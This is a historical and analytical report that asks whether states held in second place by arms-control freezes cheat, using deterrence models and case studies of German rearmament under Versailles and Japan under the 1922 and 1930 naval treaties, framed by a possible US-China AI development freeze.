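# Do states cheat on agreements that keep them in second place? Evidence from arms control and technology races

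## The question and what would count as evidence

States that may one day fight each other sometimes agree to limit their weapons. Many of these arms control agreements treat their members equally, but others fix one state behind another in a weapon or technology that both think decisive. The victors of the First World War did this to Germany in 1919, and Britain and the United States did it to Japan's navy in 1922. An agreement between the United States and China to cap or halt artificial intelligence development would probably do the same, because one of them would be ahead when they signed. The question is what the state in second place does next, and in particular whether it cheats.

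In this report, the leader is the state that is ahead in the technology when the agreement is made, and the follower is the state that is behind. A freeze is an agreement whose terms keep the follower behind. Some freezes set a fixed ratio that lets both sides build, but in unequal numbers, like the 10-to-6 naval ratio that Britain and the United States imposed on Japan. Others are one-sided bans, which forbid the follower to have what the leader keeps. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) places the Versailles limits on German military power in a tradition that goes back to Rome's disarmament of Carthage. A freeze can also be a halt in which both sides stop where they are, which preserves the gap between them even though the terms are equal.

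Governments sometimes seek such terms deliberately. Maurer argues that they have long used arms control to gain or keep an advantage, as well as for the more familiar aims of disarmament and stability. He argues that a symmetrical rule can serve this purpose as well as an unequal one if it limits the weapons in which the adversary is stronger. He also thinks the practice is defensible, because if some states are more prone to war than others, holding them back may keep the peace. The follower, however, is unlikely to see itself as more prone to war.

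A state that an agreement would keep in second place has five options. It can refuse to join, or it can sign and comply. It can turn to substitution, moving its effort into weapons or methods the agreement does not cover. It can cheat, which here means secretly doing what the agreement forbids while remaining a party to it. Or it can exit, openly leaving or repudiating the agreement, with or without the required notice. People tend to confuse these options in political debate, because a leading state that loses its advantage to a loophole still feels cheated. But only cheating depends on secrecy, so it is the only one of these problems that better inspection can solve.

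### A model of the decision to cheat

Suppose a follower gains B if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and loses L if the leader catches it in time. Let p be the probability of timely detection, meaning discovery early enough for the leader to respond before the follower profits. If compliance counts as zero, cheating is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and it pays whenever

p < B / (B + L).

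With B = 3 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75, so verification has to catch a cheat in time more than three times out of four. Verification here means the inspections, sensors, declarations and intelligence that one party uses to check another's compliance. At p = 0.6, the follower still gains 0.6 on average by cheating, but at p = 0.8 it loses 0.2.

Being in second place may raise B. Suppose a state values being behind at 0, being level at 3 and being ahead at 4, because most of what it wants from parity is safety from coercion. Suppose also that any state values the collapse of the agreement into an open race at −1. A follower that cheats its way to parity then gains 3 and risks 1, as above. A state that is already level under an equal treaty gains only 1 by cheating its way ahead and risks 4, the drop from 3 to −1, so its threshold is 0.2. Inspectors could therefore easily deter the equal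 partner and still fail to deter the follower.

That result depends on the values assigned to being level and being ahead. If being level is worth only 1 and being ahead is still worth 4, because the prize goes to whoever wins outright, the equal partner's threshold rises to 0.6, while a follower that can at best draw level has a threshold of 0.5. Being in second place therefore adds to the temptation to cheat when inferiority is itself dangerous, but every state has reason to cheat when only victory matters.

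Speed also matters because it affects p. Suppose foreign intelligence has a 30 per cent chance each year of noticing a secret programme. A programme that takes four years then has a 76 per cent chance of being noticed, just enough to deter the follower in the example. But if the leader needs two years to respond, only discoveries in the first two years are timely, and the chance of one drops to 51 per cent. The response window is the time between when the leader can act on a violation and when the violation yields a decisive gain. How long it would be for secret AI development is an open question.

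The model assumes that a government makes decisions as a single rational actor, which no government does. Also, B and L are the values that the follower's leaders believed at the time, and these are hard to establish decades later.

### After detection

Most argument about verification concerns p, the probability that a violation is detected. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this left out half the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

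Iklé carried the argument further in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes it at length. Iklé wrote that a state contemplating a violation will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had little faith in world opinion because he thought people forget quickly, and he expected the injured government to hesitate for fear of damaging policies it cared about more. He thought restoring the old military balance would not deter much either, because the violator would see the bargain as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

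In the model's terms, Iklé argued that L may be close to zero. If the worst that can happen is a return to the position without a treaty, and the follower does not mind that position, then L = 0 and the threshold is B/B, or 1. Any chance of escaping detection then makes cheating worth trying. Iklé's remedy was punishment that leaves the violator worse off than having no treaty, and he acknowledged that the injured state must be ready both to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper arms competition.

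The international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes disagree. They held that a high probability of discovery deters cheating by itself, because it reduces the expected gain whatever the prospect of sanctions. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) quotes them in order to dispute this. They are partly right, since a state caught early has at least wasted its money. But if that loss is 0.2 against a possible gain of 3, the probability of discovery must still be about 0.94 to deter cheating, so the argument works only where discovery is close to certain.

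Forty years after Iklé wrote, Roberts found far more enforcement mechanisms than Iklé had foreseen, including a role for the UN Security Council, but not much more willingness to use them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Such indifference should be less of a problem in a freeze between two great rivals, because a violation would directly harm the leader. It is still uncertain whether the leader would accept the burdens of responding that Iklé described.

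### Promises that nobody can enforce

The follower also has to ask what the leader will do with its lead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why rational states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that states hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and the other is the commitment problem. No authority can enforce promises between states, so a state that expects to be stronger next year cannot bind itself today not to use that strength. Its declining rival may then prefer to fight now. In Fearon's account, the rival fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if nobody ever attacked it.

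Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be for the declining side to prefer war now. Suppose war destroys a share d of what the two sides are contesting, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers war now whenever Δ(1 − d) > d. When d is 0.2, this means a shift of more than 25 percentage points. The shift must also be quick, because a gradual one gives the rising side time to buy off its rival with a series of concessions. Buying it off during a sudden shift would require promises about the future that the rising side will later want to break.

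A freeze raises this problem for both sides. The follower gives up the chance to catch up in return for a promise that the leader will not exploit its position or restart the race from a better place. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared he would use the advantage to demand more. A war followed that both sides wished to avoid. By the same logic, a follower may refuse a freeze because it does not trust the leader to honour it, even if it would prefer a reliable freeze to an open race.

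The leader fears breakout, which is a rapid move, whether open or secret, from the permitted level to the forbidden capability. If breakout would shift power far and fast, a leader that suspects it has reason to strike before it is complete. The threat of such a strike adds to L, which helps deterrence, but it also endangers a follower that is wrongly suspected.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

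A state that means to comply with an agreement often will not allow the inspections that could prove it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating can usually see other things as well, which the other side may use in an attack or an arms race.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the watching state has only its own intelligence to go on, a deal can hold when

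δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, G is the armed state's gain over its position after punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future slightly. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, times the chance that cheating forfeits it.

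The faster arming is likely to succeed, the more failed attempts monitoring must catch. For example, with S = 5, G = 30, k = 1 and no discounting, monitoring must catch at least a third of failed attempts if arming has a one-in-ten chance of success per period, and all of them if the chance is one in five.

Inspections raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing else, some level of inspection would support a deal however great the temptation. This is because a leader that sees everything immediately can respond exactly as it would have without a deal, and both sides save the cost of arming in the meantime. This seems right for a one-sided ban, but less obviously right for a halt, where the leader has stopped too and has given up the larger lead it would otherwise have built.

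In practice inspectors reveal other things too, so an inspected deal has to meet a second condition. What the watching state learns must not make attacking, or arming too, more attractive than keeping the deal. Whether any level of inspection satisfies both conditions depends on the weapon and the state. A ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, involves a few large plants that are hard to disguise. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, inspectors would need access to many military bases, where the work is small-scale and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing.

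Iraq is their most telling case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to revive them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It did so mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the security service that both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam's life. He had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to organise his overthrow and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings of his meetings, participants discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the invasion followed in 2003.

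States can sometimes reach an agreement despite the trade-off between verification and secrecy. When the superpowers negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had free access to American plants. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited verification, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

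Coe and Vaynman's theory explains agreements better than it explains cheating. They define a deal as an arrangement under which neither side arms or fights, so states in the model sign only what they will keep. Cheating on a signed agreement has to come from something outside the model, such as a change of government or a misjudgement of p. The model also implies a motive for leaving an agreement openly, because a state that cheats while inspectors are present may be punished when it is most exposed. If it shuts them out first, it gives up secrecy but hides its weak points.

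### Why a follower might want a freeze

The follower may have more to lose from an open race than the discussion so far implies. A freeze also restrains the leader, and without one, a leader with more money, industry or talent might pull further ahead. A follower facing such a leader could regard second place under a treaty as the best outcome available.

The model accommodates this through L. Suppose B stays at 3, but the collapse of the agreement would leave the follower at −6 instead of −1 because the leader would pull further ahead. The threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.33, so quite modest intelligence is enough to deter the follower from cheating. A freeze also saves money, and for Coe and Vaynman agreement is possible only because it avoids the cost of arming. A freeze may also make the follower safer. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its own new strength,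 or to transfer some of it away, to avoid a preventive attack.

If second place itself drives cheating, followers should cheat more than equal partners do under comparable verification, and specifically in the weapon where they are behind. If followers instead comply because they fear the leader's spare capacity, they should comply while the leader could easily outbuild them and become less willing to comply once it no longer can or will. A follower's reaction to the leader's withdrawal from an agreement is also evidence, because a state that suffers under a freeze should welcome its end.

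### What the record leaves out

Counting the agreements states keep and break would not settle the question, because governments choose what to sign. Some scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied with the example of a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals but may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. A count of violations therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of difficulty. They call this depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

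Downs and colleagues illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with two states that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A mutual cut of 5 per cent holds if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. A cut of about 37 per cent needs retaliation that never ends, and no deeper cut can hold. The arms treaties of the Cold War were mostly shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, froze land-based missile launchers at about the number each side had or was already building, and left room for more missiles on submarines. The later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles cut much deeper, but Downs and colleagues doubt that they are a fair test, because estimating what would have happened without them means projecting from a Soviet system that was about to disappear.

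Followers usually choose which freezes to accept, so one that complies may have had no plans to do anything else. Its compliance is stronger evidence if it had the means to cheat and a programme that the freeze interrupted. Refusals have to count as well, because followers refuse the deepest freezes and a tally of treaty violations omits those cases. A freeze imposed on a defeated state is also informative, because the state did not choose it.

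Cheating that was never discovered is missing from the record. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders learned of it only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Historians also know most about governments that lost a war or collapsed, because their files and officials became available afterwards, so other states may look more honest than they were.

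Accusations distort the record in the other direction, because they often come from a rival who stands to gain from them. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised the American delegation to the SALT talks, wrote about Soviet violations largely to argue that American forces were in poor shape. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological agents in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which damaged American credibility in later disputes. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They knew Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not trouble them. But a disputed accusation may still be true, and Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to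 act on it.

The best evidence is the follower's internal documents, its later admissions, and any of its weapons or plants that inspectors have examined. A rival's intelligence estimate is weaker evidence, especially when the rival was looking for a reason to leave the agreement.

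## Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the 1935 naval agreement

Germany had no choice about its freeze. The Allies wrote the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 without German negotiators and rejected most of the changes Germany requested. Germany signed because it faced the threat of an Allied invasion and a continuing naval blockade (German History in Documents and Images, *The Versailles Treaty*).

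The treaty's military clauses placed one-sided limits on Germany, which *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes in detail. Germany could keep an army of 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It had to end conscription and abolish the General Staff, which had planned its wars. Soldiers had to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that the army could not build up a trained reserve by passing young men quickly through its ranks. The treaty forbade tanks, heavy artillery, chemical weapons, military aircraft and submarines. It limited the navy to 15,000 sailors and a small fleet that included six battleships and six light cruisers.

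The preamble to these clauses described German disarmament as a step towards a general limitation of armaments, and the Allies promised to begin negotiating one immediately. No general limitation followed. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, doubt that this released Germany from its legal obligations. But they think it gave the Germans a persuasive moral argument and prepared people in Britain and America to accept Germany's eventual renunciation of the treaty.

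### The inspectors

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and the air force, began work in Germany in 1920. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other soldiers, which one of its senior British members thought far too few. The treaty let the inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, but it put them in charge only of the clauses that carried a deadline, about half of the total. The permanent bans, including those on making tanks and poison gas, had no clear supervisor.

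The Allies also let the German army appoint the liaison officers who arranged the visits. According to *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), German officials were shocked by this opportunity and used it to obstruct the inspectors wherever they could. Staff at the sites often knew about inspections in advance. Sometimes the liaison officer failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. The commissions could not punish any of this themselves and had to ask the Allied governments to apply pressure.

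Allied pressure worked at first. In July 1920, and again in May 1921, the Allies threatened to occupy more German territory if Germany did not comply. By August 1921, Germany had cut its army to 100,000 men and destroyed the weapons the Allies had designated. Shuster (2006), in *German Disarmament After World War I*, argues that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten European security, though some historians regard German disarmament as a failure.

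Inspection broke down in 1923. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had failed to pay reparations. Germany then refused to receive French or Belgian inspectors, and only three visits took place that year. After long negotiations, the military commission began its last important work in September 1924, a general inspection with almost 800 visits in six weeks.

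### Secret work before 1933

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army, the Reichswehr, from 1920 to 1926, treated its 100,000 men as the core of a larger future army. He preserved the General Staff by dividing its work among other offices, chiefly the Truppenamt, or Troop Office. The long terms of service that the Allies had imposed even helped him, because they gave him time to form a corps of professionals who could later lead a much larger force.

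To find more soldiers, the army trained short-term volunteers and had dealings with nationalist paramilitary groups. When Germans and Poles fought over Upper Silesia in 1921, Seeckt ordered officers to be available in plain clothes and had weapons supplied to the German irregulars. The army also kept units of supposed civilian labourers, which became known as the Black Reichswehr. It dissolved them after some of their members attempted a coup at Küstrin in October 1923. Burns and Urquidi suspect that the army gave irregular forces little secret help in the early 1920s except in emergencies, because Seeckt saw them as a threat to the army's monopoly, but they admit the evidence is thin.

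The inspectors could not enter the Soviet Union, which shared Germany's hostility to Poland and wanted German technology. The two countries normalised relations in April 1922, and their armies then secretly agreed to cooperate. The historian Ian Johnson uses Russian and German archives to describe the results in *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks. Seeckt first hoped to move banned production into Soviet factories, but most of these ventures failed, and the aircraft maker Junkers lost a lot of money on a plant outside Moscow. From 1925 the two armies concentrated on shared bases for training and testing.

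The first was a flying school at Lipetsk, some 500 kilometres from Moscow. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there at some point, and all seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes for testing. Gordon adds that the army formally discharged the officers it sent and disguised the aircraft as mail planes. At Kama, a tank school near Kazan, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested designs that led to the Panzers I to IV, which made up most of the tanks Germany built during the Second World War. At a third site, Tomka, scientists from both countries experimented with poison gas. The experiments convinced the German army's leaders that gas did not suit the mobile warfare they were planning.

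The German navy worked through private companies. In 1922 German money helped set up a firm in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, which kept German submarine designers in practice and up to date. Several countries built German-designed submarines, and Spain, Finland and Turkey let Germans conduct the sea trials. Captain Walter Lohmann, who managed secret funds for the navy, also put money into unrelated ventures, including a film company. When that company failed in 1927, a newspaper traced the money to the navy, and the scandal ended the career of the defence minister, Otto Gessler.

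The army also explored weapons that the treaty did not mention, such as rockets, which had little military importance in 1919. By 1932 the army was paying for rocket research and had recruited Wernher von Braun, a young engineer who later led the development of the V-2 missile.

Rocket research was substitution, not cheating, and Burns and Urquidi think that weapons production abroad by private firms was probably legal too, even where the German military subsidised it. Disguising the General Staff and taking short-term recruits clearly violated the treaty. The treaty also forbade Germany to send military missions abroad, and the army's sham discharges of officers posted to Lipetsk suggest that it knew the postings were hard to defend.

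Historians disagree about how far the civilian government was involved. Seeckt wrote in September 1922 that the government must have no part in the Soviet negotiations, nor even official knowledge of them, and Johnson describes the government as largely ignorant of them. But Burns and Urquidi cite research which found that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least the outline of the army's secret operations, and that some actively supported them. This is consistent with Seeckt's wording, which rules out only official knowledge. Germany was a democracy at the time, and its elected parliament and free press helped to expose the cheating but did not prevent it.

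### What the Allies knew

The Allies discovered much of this while their inspectors were still in Germany. By January 1925 they had identified the disguised General Staff and the short-term recruits, and in June they sent Germany a list of thirteen violations with several dozen specific charges. They knew less about the Soviet bases, but on 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published an account of the secret dealings between the German and Soviet armies, after the owner of Junkers had leaked details to members of the German parliament. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the evasions to parliament at length that month.

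Eight days after the *Guardian* story, the Allies announced that the inspectors would leave. The military commission dissolved on 31 January 1927. War on the Rocks quotes the commission's final report, which concluded that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". But Marshal Foch, the French chairman of the Allied military committee, had given Germany what TIME's *Momentous Transition* called a "clean bill of disarmament".

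The main reason for this contrast is that Britain and France had never agreed on whether the violations were deliberate. At a conference in April 1920, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, said he did not doubt the German government's good faith, but the French prime minister, Alexandre Millerand, said he did doubt it. The Allies could reasonably give the Germans more time if they were trying to disarm and failing, but more time would only help them if they were deliberately evading the treaty. Two months later, Foch's committee drafted a statement that accused Germany of "bad faith", and Lloyd George had the words changed to "lack of goodwill".

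France used force in the Ruhr, but over reparations, not disarmament. Britain dissociated itself from the occupation, and inspections stopped. According to Koch and colleagues, France felt afterwards that it could not act without Britain. In October 1925 Germany, France and Britain agreed in the Locarno Pact to respect the demilitarisation of the Rhineland, which raised hopes of a lasting settlement. Neither France nor Britain then wanted to risk those hopes over police barracks and staff appointments. The British also feared that strict enforcement would destabilise Germany and help the communists take power.

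After 1927 the League of Nations was responsible for supervision, but it never carried out an inspection, and no government asked it to. Foch's committee kept sending complaints to a conference of Allied ambassadors in Paris. Some were trivial, such as a complaint that German officers had attended a ski championship in the demilitarised Rhineland. The British representative repeatedly refused to support any protest, saying that these matters now belonged to the League.

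Britain's own intelligence remained good. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, reported an estimate that Germany had trained about 7,000 men beyond the legal limit in the previous year. He also reported that a Swedish firm was building three-man armoured vehicles for the German army, and cited information on illegal arms manufacture at eight plants. He noted that the German defence ministry's telephone directory had a section called "Generalstab", or General Staff. Yet he concluded that the German army was not a menace to the peace of Europe.

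Detection was therefore likely, but the prospect did little to deter Germany because the penalties were small. When the Allies caught a violation, they usually asked Germany to stop that activity, and often settled for less. Only the threat of occupation made the consequences of discovery serious, and by 1925 the Allies were no longer willing to use it. Iklé identified this weakness in 1961.

### What the secret work was worth

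Burns and Urquidi conclude that the evasions up to 1932 did not significantly increase Germany's military strength. In their view, careful recruitment, good officers and strict discipline, all of which the treaty allowed, did far more. By contrast, Johnson argues in War on the Rocks that Hitler would have been unable to launch his wars without the technical results of the work in Russia.

These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Burns and Urquidi assessed how strong Germany was in 1932, and a few prototypes and a thousand airmen and engineers added little to that strength. Johnson is concerned with how quickly Germany could arm once it decided to, and a tested tank design helps a good deal with that because a factory can start building it without years of trials. His claim about Hitler's wars is harder to accept. German firms were also designing weapons in Sweden, the Netherlands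 and Germany itself, and Germany rearmed openly for more than four years before the war. Without the Soviet bases, Germany would still have armed, though probably later and less well.

Historians also disagree about whether the secret work grew when the inspectors left. Burns and Urquidi say it did not. Koch and colleagues report that research sped up and production of forbidden weapons began to accelerate. They draw partly on Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception, who found in *Covert German Rearmament* (1984) that the end of inspections let design and testing proceed with less concealment. Krupp, for example, moved its secret design office back to its main works in Essen. Gordon, who also builds on Whaley, describes new airfields in parts of Germany that foreign military attachés rarely visited.

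Whaley's side of this dispute looks stronger. Burns and Urquidi wrote in 1968, when fewer documents were available, and they warn that governments that violate treaties may not leave records for historians to find. Lipetsk also expanded greatly in 1927, although the inspectors' departure may not have been the cause. By then the Soviet and German armies had lost most of their industrial ventures and were putting more effort into the bases.

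### Hitler's rearmament

Hitler came to power in January 1933. *German Rearmament and the West, 1932-1933* (Bennett 1979) rejects the idea that this was a radical break with the past, and the army had already planned its own expansion in the last years of the republic. But the scale of rearmament grew under Hitler. The Soviet bases closed in 1933, partly because he felt less need to hide his programme abroad. Krupp was to deliver 100 tanks by March 1934 and 650 more by March 1935. By 1934 the parts for twelve submarines were at the Kiel naval base, ready for assembly.

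Germany began to repudiate the treaty openly in March 1935. It announced that it had an air force and would no longer observe the air clauses, and a week later it reintroduced conscription. The new army was to have 36 divisions and 500,000 men, compared with ten divisions and 100,000 men under the treaty. Germany had prepared in secret for fifteen years, but a force of this size needed conscripts and mass production, which no government could have hidden for long.

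Germany concealed much larger sums after it repudiated the treaty than before, though the figures are not strictly comparable. Gordon puts the secret fund that paid for the new airfields after the inspectors left at 10 million reichsmarks. In 1936 Germany's published defence budget was about 340 million reichsmarks, while a secret budget closer to its real spending came to more than 3 billion. By then Germany was concealing how much it spent and how little it had so far received in return.

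Whaley describes this as a switch from hiding strength to hiding weakness. The air force repainted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays. It also showed foreigners a hand-built bomber that could outrun several foreign fighters but that Germany could not mass-produce at the same quality. The British and French, who had accepted low estimates of German airpower for years, now accepted inflated ones. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France and Britain protested but did not act. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree a military response would have succeeded quickly.

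Better intelligence could have helped the Allies in 1936, when they overestimated Germany. It would have made less difference in the 1920s, when they knew about many of the violations and chose not to act on them.

### A ratio that Germany proposed

On 18 June 1935, three months after Hitler's announcements, Britain and Germany exchanged the notes that make up the *Anglo-German Naval Agreement*. Germany had proposed limiting its fleet to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage, and Britain accepted. The agreement replaced the naval clauses of Versailles and allowed Germany to own submarines again, up to 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, with a right to claim equality later.

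Historians have given different reasons for Britain's decision to sign the agreement. Hall (2009) writes in *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935* that some treat it as the beginning of appeasement and others as an attempt to win Hitler's favour, and that no study had yet explained it completely. Britain certainly hoped to hold the German navy to about a third of the size of its own. The agreement damaged Britain's relations with France and Italy, because only two months earlier Britain had joined them in promising to oppose any further German changes to the Versailles settlement.

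The agreement was formally a severe freeze that fixed Germany at roughly a third of the leader's strength, but it required very little in practice. Germany's fleet was so far below the ceiling that its shipyards would need years to reach it, and the agreement legalized the submarines that Germany was already preparing in secret. The first of them entered service eleven days after the exchange of notes. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement, so Germany's compliance with the overall ratio is weak evidence that a follower will respect a ceiling that holds it back.

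Germany did cheat on the size of individual ships. The three "pocket battleships" it began building in 1929 exceeded the Versailles tonnage limits. Germany later told Britain that its new battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, the limit in the naval treaties of the time, which Germany formally accepted in 1937. The real figure was more than 41,000 tons. The extra tonnage gave Germany a better-protected ship than its rivals expected, but the fleet as a whole remained far below the ceiling.

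Germany openly ended the 1935 naval agreement before it had built enough ships to break it. In January 1939 Hitler approved the Z Plan, a building programme that would eventually have taken the fleet past the 35 per cent limit. On 28 April, four weeks after Britain guaranteed Poland's independence, he denounced the agreement, which both governments had called permanent, in a speech to the Reichstag. When war broke out in September, work on the plan's largest ships had barely begun, and the German surface fleet was still far below the limit.

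## Japan under the naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

Unlike Germany, Japan could have refused its freeze. It had been on the winning side in the First World War, and in November 1921 it came to a conference in Washington as the third naval power, behind Britain and the United States. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing that countries stop building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of every large fleet. He offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them unfinished. The U.S. Naval Institute calls his speech shocking, because he also named the ships that the other countries should scrap.

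The 1922 treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years. The same 5:5:3 ratio applied to aircraft carriers. Smaller warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number.

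The 1922 naval treaty required Japan to abandon fourteen capital ships that it was building or planning, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. Downs and colleagues would call this a deep agreement, so it is a much better test than the Anglo-German agreement of 1935 of whether a state in second place will cheat.

The treaty also banned new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, though it could still fortify Hawaii. Britain accepted the ban for Hong Kong, but its possessions were covered only east of the 110° east meridian, so Britain could still build a base at Singapore. Japan had to leave Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups as they were. An American fleet attacking Japan would therefore have to fight thousands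 of miles from its nearest large dockyard, so Japan's 60 per cent was worth more near home than the ratio suggests.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government had to tell the others the displacement and main dimensions of every new capital ship and carrier, and the others had to take its word or rely on their own intelligence.

### What the codebreakers knew

The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907, according to a Japan Society review of Sadao Asada's history of the two navies. Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong, slightly below that threshold, and Japan might win a war. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong, and the planners expected Japan to lose.

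The navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, led the Japanese delegation and announced that Japan wanted a proportion "slightly greater than 60 percent". In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, Hughes told the ambassador to do his utmost to stop the Japanese government from insisting on that proportion.

Hughes could be firm because he was reading Japan's instructions. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, an American codebreaking office in New York, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code. The U.S. Army estimates that the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. On 28 November, Tokyo cabled its delegates to fall back to 65 per cent if necessary. As a last resort, they could accept 60 if they obtained a guarantee about Pacific fortifications. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history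 by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the decrypts as having mixed importance, because some arrived late and repeated what was already in the press. But it says they helped the Americans bring Japan down to its minimum position.

The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Kato accepted 60 per cent in return for the ban on fortifications. The leading powers had conceded only the minimum needed for Japan to sign. This was good bargaining, but it left Japanese supporters of the treaty with little to show their critics. In 1931, after the State Department had closed his bureau, Yardley published a book about the bureau's work, and Japanese readers learned how the Americans had outmanoeuvred their delegates.

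### Two admirals named Kato

The treaty's fiercest Japanese critic was Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation to the minister. Both men knew that the United States could outbuild Japan, but they drew opposite conclusions.

Kato Tomosaburo thought Japan could not fight the United States. A war would require foreign loans, and only the United States was rich enough to lend the money. Military spending already took nearly half of the Japanese budget. A naval race would ruin Japan and leave it further behind, while a treaty would restrain the Americans too. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* also says that Japan would face a smaller American fleet in return for limiting its own.

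Kato Kanji argued that the United States did not need a large navy in peacetime, because it had the factories to build one once a war began. Japan would have to win early with the ships it already had, so he thought it needed a high peacetime ratio more than the Americans did. He also believed that Japan had a right to equality and that Britain and the United States had coerced it into accepting less.

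*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) traces how opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy of arms limitation grew among officers, particularly on the Naval General Staff, which planned operations. Kato Tomosaburo, whom Asada considers the navy's last effective leader, became prime minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923. By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the General Staff and had helped to write a new national defence policy that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and described a clash as inevitable.

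The cuts also damaged careers. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. When Kato Kanji took command of the main fleet in 1926, he made it train relentlessly at night to compensate for the treaty ratio. In August 1927 a double collision during one of these exercises caused 120 casualties, and afterwards he told his commanders to train harder.

### The London treaty of 1930

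The Washington Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and a race to build cruisers followed. Britain, the United States and Japan failed to stop it at a conference in Geneva in 1927, where Britain and the United States quarrelled more with each other than with Japan. All three succeeded in London in 1930. The tonnages below come from the Washington and London treaties. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the full text of the London treaty.

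| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
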